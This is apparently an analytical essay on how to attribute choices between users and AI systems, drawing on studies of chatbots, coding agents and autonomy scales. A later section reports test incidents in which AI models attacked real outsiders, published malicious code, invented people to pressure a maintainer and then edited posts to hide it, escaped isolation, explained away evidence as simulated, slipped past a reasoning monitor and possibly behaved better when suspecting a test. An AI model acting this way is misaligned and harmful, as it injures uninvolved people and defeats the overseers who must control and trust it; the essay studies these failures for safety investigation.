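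Their ratings of who had shaped the goal also changed, but in different directions. The average rating of how much the chatbot had shaped it fell by only 0.4 points, although individual ratings moved by 1.6. One participant agreed with the finished plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study was small, all ten people used AI often, and some may have adopted the numbers they saw on screen.

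One participant, who had asked the chatbot for options and then picked among them, objected that CoTrace's analysis missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". The objection is fair, because CoTrace can't count a choice that a person makes but never states as a requirement.

### Vague users and silent agents

To change one condition at a time, Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant. The assistant introduced about 31% of the requirements in the ordinary version and 70% when the simulated user was vague and hesitant. For example, after one user suggested that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a survey of earlier research, the assistant required the survey to be a single continuous narrative without subheadings.

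This result is a useful check that the measure responds in the right direction, but it reveals little about people, since the researchers had told the simulated users to be vague. It also shows that the same models, on the same kinds of task, can introduce less than a third or more than two thirds of the requirements, depending on how the user writes.

The results for agents are harder to explain. Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot logs with records of people working with agents, which could use tools without sending a message first. The agents introduced a much smaller share of the requirements than the chatbots did.

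| Task | Chatbots' share of requirements | Agents' share of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Different people had produced the two sets of records, partly with different models, so the researchers repeated the comparison in simulation. The two simulated versions were identical except that one required the assistant to send a message before each tool use. The assistant introduced 42.9% of the requirements when it had to write first and 24.5% when it didn't. Without the rule, it usually wrote only after using a tool, mostly to report what it had done. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents act more autonomously but take less initiative in shaping goals.

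The silent assistants probably didn't choose much less. A travel plan needs somewhere to have dinner whether or not anyone states a requirement about it, and if the user didn't pick the restaurant, the assistant did. CoTrace may not count such a choice, because it instructs the judge to extract only conditions that someone stated or adopted as binding, and to leave out the content itself, implementation methods and "one-off decisions". An assistant that puts a nearby restaurant in the plan therefore hasn't introduced a requirement unless it also says that dinner must be near the hotel.

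Part of the gap may still be real. A model that has to announce a plan may adopt constraints it would not otherwise have followed. Announcing the plan also gives the user something to answer, and those conversations were longer, at 17.0 turns against 13.7. Counts of stated requirements can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to run each request many times, list the features that vary between results, and check which of them the user's messages had fixed. If the silent agents' plans contained as many unrequested features as the others, the silent agents had chosen just as much.

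Even when an assistant states a requirement, the user may have no chance to object before the assistant acts on it. In the simulations, assistants fulfilled 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them, so a user could overrule those only by having the assistant redo the work.

Coding agents do much more between messages, so their conversations leave out more. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's commitment to a choice as the moment it decides to take it, "in its reasoning or in its code". A user who reads only the messages may not see the reasoning or the code. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) therefore proposes that reviewers examine the agent's recorded reasoning, tool use and file changes. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same hidden assumption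 into each, so the tests may not expose it. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Konrad and colleagues argue that agents now make software architecture decisions that nobody reviews.

### Starting from the finished code

One can also find silent choices by starting from the result. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add features to a website for managing conference submissions. One task was to control who could see what about each paper, and the other was to list and rank suitable reviewers. Each programmer did one task with Claude Code and the other with Aporia, which uses the same model but first asks yes-or-no questions about the design and keeps the answers in an editable list. Afterwards the programmers described from memory the rules their website followed, and the researchers compared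 the descriptions with the code.

Of the rules that programmers described, 12.1% were wrong with Claude Code and 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open its PDF. Another never mentioned how the site ranked reviewers, and the code listed them alphabetically.

CoTrace would probably miss the alphabetical order because nobody had stated it as a requirement, though it determines whose name an organiser sees first. Kasibatla and colleagues found it by looking at what the code did. The open PDF is harder to classify because it may have been an oversight, like the missing check on buyers' balances at Quoine, in which case nobody chose it.

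The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, partly because every answer to a question counted as a decision. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" to some questions. The more accurate descriptions are better evidence than the count that people knew what they had accepted.

In Aporia, the system chooses most of the questions, which matters because people may not notice a decision until someone asks about it. In the researchers' example, a conference organiser called Nikos sees a question about hiding reviewers' names from authors, which reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. If an agent had given him a long plan instead, he might have approved it without noticing that it hid only the reviewers' names.

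### Who proposes and who selects

A person who picks one of an agent's suggestions chooses only among the options the agent offered. Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, recorded separately who proposed an option and who made the final choice. They had built a language model for research and engineering with the help of AI agents, and they collected reports on 769 tasks from 56 participants. AI proposed 64.6% of the methods, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of cases. The most common pattern, at 55.4%, was that AI proposed a method and a person selected it. For goals, that pattern accounted for only 16.9% of decisions, and people made the final choice in 93.4%.

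Recording proposals and selections separately is better than naming one decision-maker, but the categories don't distinguish a researcher who weighed five methods and chose one from a researcher who agreed to the only method offered. The figures also depend on the participants' own reports, which can't include decisions the participants didn't notice.

In the agents' logs, the median participant's agents took 11 actions per prompt in early August 2026 and 28.5 four weeks later, which suggests that there was more and more to notice. Guo and colleagues argue that the increase doesn't show growing autonomy, because each human judgement simply directed more work. It could also mean that more choices went unreported. Anthropic has evidence for both readings. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight where users kept control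 of execution. But experts' prompts also set off more than twice as many actions as novices', and experts tend to give more precise directions. The number of actions per prompt is therefore a poor measure of who is choosing.

### Ten choices in one coding task

A record of individual choices can be turned into a single number for the system. Give each choice i a weight w_i, and let d_i be the part of it that the system determined, from 0 to 1. If the system carried out all the choices, its share of the task is

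S = Σ w_i d_i / Σ w_i.

A choice that the user or the developer settled has d = 0, and so does one left to chance.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An organiser asks a coding agent to control access to the papers on a conference website. She says that authors must not see who is reviewing their paper, that outsiders must not be able to open a paper's page, and that administrators can see everything. The agent asks whether to hide the authors' names from reviewers, and she says yes. It decides everything else without asking, except whether to write tests, which its developer has instructed it always to do.

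| Choice | Who determined it | System's part (d) | Equal weight | Weight by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors can't see who reviews their paper | User | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Outsiders can't open a paper's page | User | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Administrators can see everything | User | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reviewers can't see the authors' names | User and system | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers can read each other's reviews at once | System | 1 | 1 | 5 |
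| Authors can read reviews only after the decision | System | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A refused visitor gets an error page | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The error page gives no reason for the refusal | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared function does all the checks | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent writes automated tests | Developer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the system's share is 5.5/10, or 55%. If each choice is weighted by how much it matters to the conference, the share is 13.5/30, or 45%. If we call a system an agent when its share is above half, this one is an agent under the first weighting and a tool under the second, even though the same choices were made by the same parties.

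Later events can change the verdict again. Suppose several reviewers turn out to have copied the first review they read. The organiser may now think that letting them read it was the most important choice, and raise its weight from 5 to 15. The share becomes 23.5/40, or 59%. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent this, but people often can't tell that a choice matters until they see its consequences.

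### Weights and divisions

If no choice may count more than five times as much as another, the system's share in this example can range from 21%, with the most weight on the choices that the organiser and the developer settled, to 85%, with the most weight on the system's. If the system had settled only one of the ten choices, its share could not exceed 36% (5/14) under the same limit. The share is therefore useful when one side settled so many of the choices that every reasonable weighting leads to the same conclusion. In closer cases, the list of choices is more informative than the share.

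Splitting a choice into parts has a similar effect. Hiding the reviewers' names, email addresses and universities could count as three choices instead of one. The organiser settled all three, so with equal weights the system's share falls from 5.5/10 to 5.5/12, or 46%, which reverses the verdict. An analyst can avoid this by giving the original choice a fixed weight and dividing it among the parts, but must then defend the original list of choices. Requirements are a sensible unit because each can pass or fail separately. Even so, the small Llama model found 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 under the same written definition.

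Weights would be less arbitrary if they came from users. Researchers could show users the alternative to each choice and ask how much they would have minded it, or could record which choices users go back and change. This would work fairly well for a private holiday, but a conference's access rules also matter to authors and reviewers, whom the organiser might not consult.

People may agree about who did what and still disagree about how to respond. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students act as teaching assistants and review how students had used a chatbot for an assignment. The two reviewers noticed broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave Student A a score of 0 and the other left it at 100. Neither changed the score after seeing the CoTrace analysis.

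### Contributions that may be inseparable

The value of 0.5 for hiding the authors' names is the least certain entry in the system's column. The organiser might never have thought of the question herself, and the agent would not have hidden the names without her answer. Each would therefore get full credit for the choice under a test that removes one contribution at a time. Splitting the credit equally is reasonable, but it is only a convention. One could also give the organiser all the credit, because determining a choice means settling which option is taken. The system's share with equal weights would then be exactly 50%.

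Joint influence of this kind is common. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had introduced, and in 18 cases the user was reacting to a draft or other material from the assistant.

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang believe it is often impossible to trace a choice to either the person or the AI system. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), they describe a design agent that learns a client's taste from her feedback while she picks up ideas from its designs. After enough rounds, they argue, nobody can say whether a feature came from the client or the agent. They call this "unmappability".

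Courts can't apply a rule based on who contributed what when the contributions are inseparable, and a rule that ignores contributions would treat very different works alike even when their contributions can be separated. If each kind of work had its own rule, courts would have to sort works into the two kinds, which would often be subjective. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent for purely practical reasons.

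Their example combines the question of where the client and the agent got their tastes with the question of who chose a particular feature of this design. A painter who learned her sense of colour from a teacher still chooses the colours in her own pictures. Similarly, the client's past feedback can explain why the agent tends to use blue, but that doesn't mean she chose blue for this poster. The choice is hers if she asked for blue or considered the alternatives and kept it.

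The objection is stronger for a single feature that both sides kept reworking. If a slogan went back and forth thirty times, there may be no fact about who determined it. But the system's overall share can still be estimated if only a few features are like this. If the contributions to two of ten equally weighted choices can't be separated, the system could get anywhere from no credit to full credit for each, so its share is uncertain by 20 percentage points. This makes a close case undecidable but doesn't change the result in a one-sided case. Mukherjee and Chang also accept that clear logs can make contributions separable, and work with software agents often leaves detailed logs. Their conclusion is most convincing for long collaborations that nobody recorded.

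### Five roles for a user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role its design leaves to the user, not by a count of choices.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
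| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems that stop the agent and signs off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and stress that developers can set this independently of the agent's abilities. The same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

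People can know an agent's level before a task begins, but they can apply the criterion only once there are choices to examine. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. These bodies would first have the agent work alone, then add help from a user step by step until it succeeds often enough. The test measures the least help the agent needs, which may differ from how much its users actually decide.

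In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the user became vague, although its design stayed the same. The levels can't capture this difference, and they can even rank two tasks in the wrong order. An observer who wrote forty pages of specifications before starting a level 5 agent may have decided most of the result, far more than a consultant who answers every question with "whatever you think".

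Users may also not fill the role that a design gives them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, found that 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. They were little more than observers of those actions, although the design made them approvers.

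## AI models that attacked real systems during tests

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models worked for many hours without anyone watching, and some of them broke into real computer systems or tried to deceive real people, though nobody had told them to do either. The models made and carried out choices that mattered a great deal to outsiders, so the criterion should apply to these cases. But the testers had also made more of the choices than a short account of the incidents suggests.

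### The incidents

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a practice network to find a hidden piece of data called the flag.

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in exercises that an outside company built. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers install code from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all apparently run by security firms that check new uploads. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when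 it worked out that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

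OpenAI's incident was larger. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, set up their own message board and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026) attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. With so many agents exchanging messages, it may be possible to show that the agents chose the target but not which of them did.

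### Who had settled what

The testers set the end in every case, and the models chose means that nobody had specified. The same division between ends and means applied to Aristotle's steward, but it is too coarse here because the testers had also settled some of the means. They had asked for a break-in, so the models chose only whom to attack and how.

| Choice | In Anthropic's tests | In UK AISI's test |
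|---|---|---|
| To find the flag by breaking in | Testers | Testers |
| To connect the model to the internet | Nobody: a misconfiguration left the connection open | Testers, so that the model could download tools |
| To switch off the filters that normally block hacking | Testers | Testers |
| To attack a real outsider | Model | Model |
| Which method to use | Model, in one case after a hint in the exercise | Model |

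In Anthropic's tests, the model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, which was false. It was not told which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had not prescribed a method. Mythos 5 chose its method after reading a document in the exercise, and Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended that method as the solution. The method therefore came partly from the designers, but Mythos 5 itself decided to use it on a public repository and later to use a stranger's login details.

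UK AISI deliberately gave its models internet access but did not tell them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that instruction necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Those runs are weaker evidence of what the model would do with a fair task, although UK AISI notes that the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so the same set-up usually did not lead to an attack.

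Under the amended criterion, choices that developers have settled also count as theirs. No engineer at Anthropic picked the maintainer or the repository, so those choices still count as the model's. The disposition behind them is harder to attribute. Anthropic had some warning, since its earlier reports on its models described milder forms of the same recklessness, but it searched its training data for a cause and found no definite one. As with the imagined trading network that asked an absurd price in an empty market, the developer trained the disposition into the model without choosing it. Now that Anthropic knows about the disposition, releasing the model unchanged would be closer to a choice.

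Under the fourth step, the testers' power to overrule the model counts for very little. They could in principle have stopped a run at any moment, but UK AISI noticed the activity only because its security team saw unusual data leaving the system, after the model had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, in one case about seven months after the incident.

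### Sixteen facts and one instruction

After an incident, testers can return the system to the moment before the choice, change one thing and see whether it chooses differently. This was impossible with Allen's picture or Workday's rejections.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a set of such replays, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail. A long task produces more text than a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona" for the maintainer, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another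 program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine settings, from no added statements to all 16.

They also questioned Mythos 5 directly. With about four statements added, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements added, it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in every replay.

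The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued attacking in three of 25 replays. That is alarming for an explicit prohibition, but the instruction did stop most of the attacks, when adding 16 facts had stopped none. With so few replays, the true rate of continued attacks could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Anthropic's replays of the repository incident gave a partly similar result. Signs that the repository was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A single line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Plain statements of fact did not stop the model in UK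 AISI's replays, possibly because they were part of a long summary, whereas Anthropic put its line in the latest output.

Instructions worked better when the model had read them recently. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since.

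This complicates the second step of the criterion, which is to determine who settled each choice. If a tester names the permitted targets, and the system follows that limit for one step but often drops it three steps later, the tester settled the choice of targets only for a while. Someone who read only the instructions would wrongly conclude that the tester had settled it for the whole task.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

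During the incidents, Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the people and systems it was attacking were simulated. Its evidence for this was poor, which weakens any comparison with a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer had to be part of the test because no responsible tester would send it to attack a stranger, which assumes that the testers wanted the attack.

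Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence from the repository incident correctly by showing fresh copies of the model each output in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect. The pattern is well supported, since ignorance alone should sometimes have led the model to conclusions that stopped it from finishing.

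### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Anthropic's models therefore seem to have improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the later models may have held back because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it respects limits, in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it far more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure may overstate how badly it would behave on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its attacks were still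 outside its instructions.

The test set-up also made a large difference to how often models took harmful actions. In a replication that Anthropic built, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs and Mythos 5 in roughly 80%. Opus 5's rates of 1% and 30% come from different tests and can't be averaged, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat either as a fixed property of the model.

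When explaining why they stopped, five of the eight models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have a perfect score on this measure only because it couldn't get past those obstacles.

### The mouse and the cheese

Replays change something about the world and record whether the system's behaviour changes with it. One of the main rival definitions of an agent rests on the same idea and doesn't consider who made the choices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

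Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It goes left or right, may slip on ice, and may find cheese where it ends up. Three variables describe one trial: the mouse's decision (D), its position (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). The decision affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the causal graph is D → X → U.

Each variable also has a mechanism that governs how it comes about. For D this is the mouse's decision rule, for X it is how slippery the ice is, and for U it is where the cheese tends to be. Let p be the chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the chance that the cheese is on the right. Its chances of getting the cheese are then

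going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%. When an experimenter changes q to 0.1, as in *Discovering Agents*, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. It will also switch sides if q stays at 0.9 but worse ice lowers p to 0.25. The graph therefore gets two more arrows to the decision rule, one from the cheese's mechanism and one from the ice's.

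The method uses one difference between these arrows to identify the mouse's goal. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. As DeepMind (2022) explains, the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, because the ice mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect in this way, so the method labels the cheese as the mouse's goal and D as its decision. A mouse that always went right, wherever the cheese was, would get no such arrows and would not be an agent.

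*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) builds on the definition and proves that a system can adapt well to a wide range of changes only if it has learned a causal model of its surroundings. The proof recovers that model from the system's choices. In the mouse example, an experimenter could move the cheese to the left in a growing share of trials. If the mouse switches sides when that share reaches 44%, it must have put the original chance of cheese on the right at about 90%, because the chance is then 0.56 × 0.9, or roughly one half.

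Critics have pointed out that the method in *Discovering Agents* depends on how someone describes the system. One reader objected that the paper treats similar quantities as mechanisms in one example and as ordinary variables in another. Kenton, the lead author, expects that merging variables would not usually hide the presence of an agent, but has no results on this. Judging agency by who makes the substantive choices has much the same weakness, because the result depends on how an analyst divides up the choices.

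### Applying the mouse test to Mythos 5

Mythos 5 counts as an agent under this definition. When one way of getting its software published failed, it tried others, and it gave up on some attacks when the obstacles were too great. Its behaviour depended on what would get it closer to the flag.

In the replays, the model's behaviour depended very little on whether a real person would be hurt. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The criterion treats the two models alike because both chose a real target and attacked it, but a safety team would want to know that Opus 4.7 was influenced by whether it had permission.

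Telling the model that the attack could no longer lead to the flag would be a closer analogue of cutting the mouse's position off from the cheese. If the model then stopped, that would be good evidence that it had attacked to get the flag. If it carried on, something else was sustaining the attack, such as a habit of continuing what it had begun. Anthropic suspects that such momentum played a part.

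### A definition by internal elements

Other definitions depend on what a system contains. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires five elements: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in the situation, constraint (what the system may do), and feedback. A system that completely lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. Systems that have all five at least in part can be agents to different degrees. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

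Ferreira's definition requires an agent to recognise some limits, so a system that recognised none would not be an agent, however dangerous it was. Mythos 5 probably meets this requirement, because an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. But Ferreira also writes, about assistants that act under a person's authority, that a system can "lose agency if its behavior drifts outside what it was authorized to do". On that view, Mythos 5 became less of an agent when it attacked strangers' systems. Judged by who makes the substantive choices, it was most clearly an agent then, because nobody else had chosen to attack them.

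The disagreement arises because the two definitions have different purposes. Ferreira wants to specify what makes a good assistant, which includes staying within its authority. The criterion is meant for identifying who made a choice, even a bad one.

### Random draws and close instructions

A program that draws up a chess tournament by lot decides who plays whom, in which hall and at what hour. It makes perhaps several hundred choices, while the organiser only presses a button. If a system is credited with every choice that its user and developer left open, this program is an agent. Yet it doesn't adapt to anything, and would keep sending players to a cold hall even if playing there made them ill.

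The scoring used earlier avoids this by giving the system no credit for what chance decides. That is the right result, but the criterion doesn't explain how to tell a random outcome from a choice. The test by Kenton and colleagues offers a way to do so. An outcome was selected if it would have been different had its consequences been different, and otherwise it was random. A language model also picks its words partly at random, but the odds depend heavily on the task, so one would have to apply the test to each feature of the result.

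The opposite case is a warehouse robot whose operator specifies the box, the shelf, the route and the speed, so the robot decides only how hard to grip. If the boxes become slippery, it learns to grip harder. Because it adapts to the effects of its actions, it is an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, even though the operator makes almost all the choices that matter to people.

| System | The criterion | Kenton and colleagues | Ferreira |
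|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament drawn by lot | Agent if chance counts as the system's choice, otherwise not | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Closely instructed robot | Mostly a tool | Agent | Probably not, since it doesn't weigh what matters |
| Mythos 5 attacking the maintainer | Agent in its choice of target and method | Agent | Agent at the minimum, but outside its authority |

It seems best to use the adaptation test first, to establish whether a system makes any choices, and then the criterion, to establish which of the choices in a task it made. Neither can replace the other. For example, we can't infer from the fact that Mythos 5 adapts that the testers, not the model, decided on a break-in.

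### What a safety team could learn

The criterion is most useful to incident investigators for finding choices that nobody authorised. They list the decisions that affected outsiders, remove those that the testers or the developer had settled, and examine the rest. In UK AISI's incident, this would leave the choice of a real project, the invented identities and the edited posts. Investigators can also use the list to identify remedies. UK AISI is now restricting network access, which takes some of these choices away from the model, and adding monitoring during the test, which lets people overrule other choices in time.

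The investigator still needs a separate standard for what the model was allowed to do. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the repository incident and chose most of them itself. Most were presumably ordinary steps in a permitted exercise, and knowing who chose them would not distinguish them from the upload.

Judging agency by who makes the substantive choices has the advantage of not relying on what a model writes about itself. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The model's instructions and the record of its actions are enough to establish that it chose a public repository.

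The criterion doesn't explain why the model made the choice. Mythos 5 may have mistaken the strangers for actors, been willing to attack them anyway to get the flag, or just continued a plan it had begun. Its choices would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ, since better evidence about its surroundings might correct a mistake but wouldn't change indifference. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Rather than count the models' choices, it read their reasoning, ran replays and examined their internal workings.

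Good behaviour in a test is just as ambiguous. Opus 5.5 never attacked anyone in UK AISI's scenarios, but a model that had noticed the test would make the same choices there as one that respects other people's systems. Safety teams most need to tell these two kinds of model apart.

### Failing the task

One response is for the developer to make certain choices in advance instead of leaving them to the model. For example, a developer could require its models to fail a task rather than work around their rules. The developer would then decide what happens when the goal and the rules conflict, while the model would still choose how to pursue the goal within the rules.

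Such a rule suits UK AISI's faulty prompts well, because a model that concluded no permitted solution existed would have reported that and stopped. Training may not make a model do this reliably, especially if it also rewards the model for finding flags.

The rule would have helped less in Anthropic's tests, where the prompts set no limits on targets. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, so by its own account it was not working around anything. Mythos 5 tended to explain away the evidence, which could defeat the rule in the same way. The model also needs some way to fail. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders only after finding that it could not abort its task.
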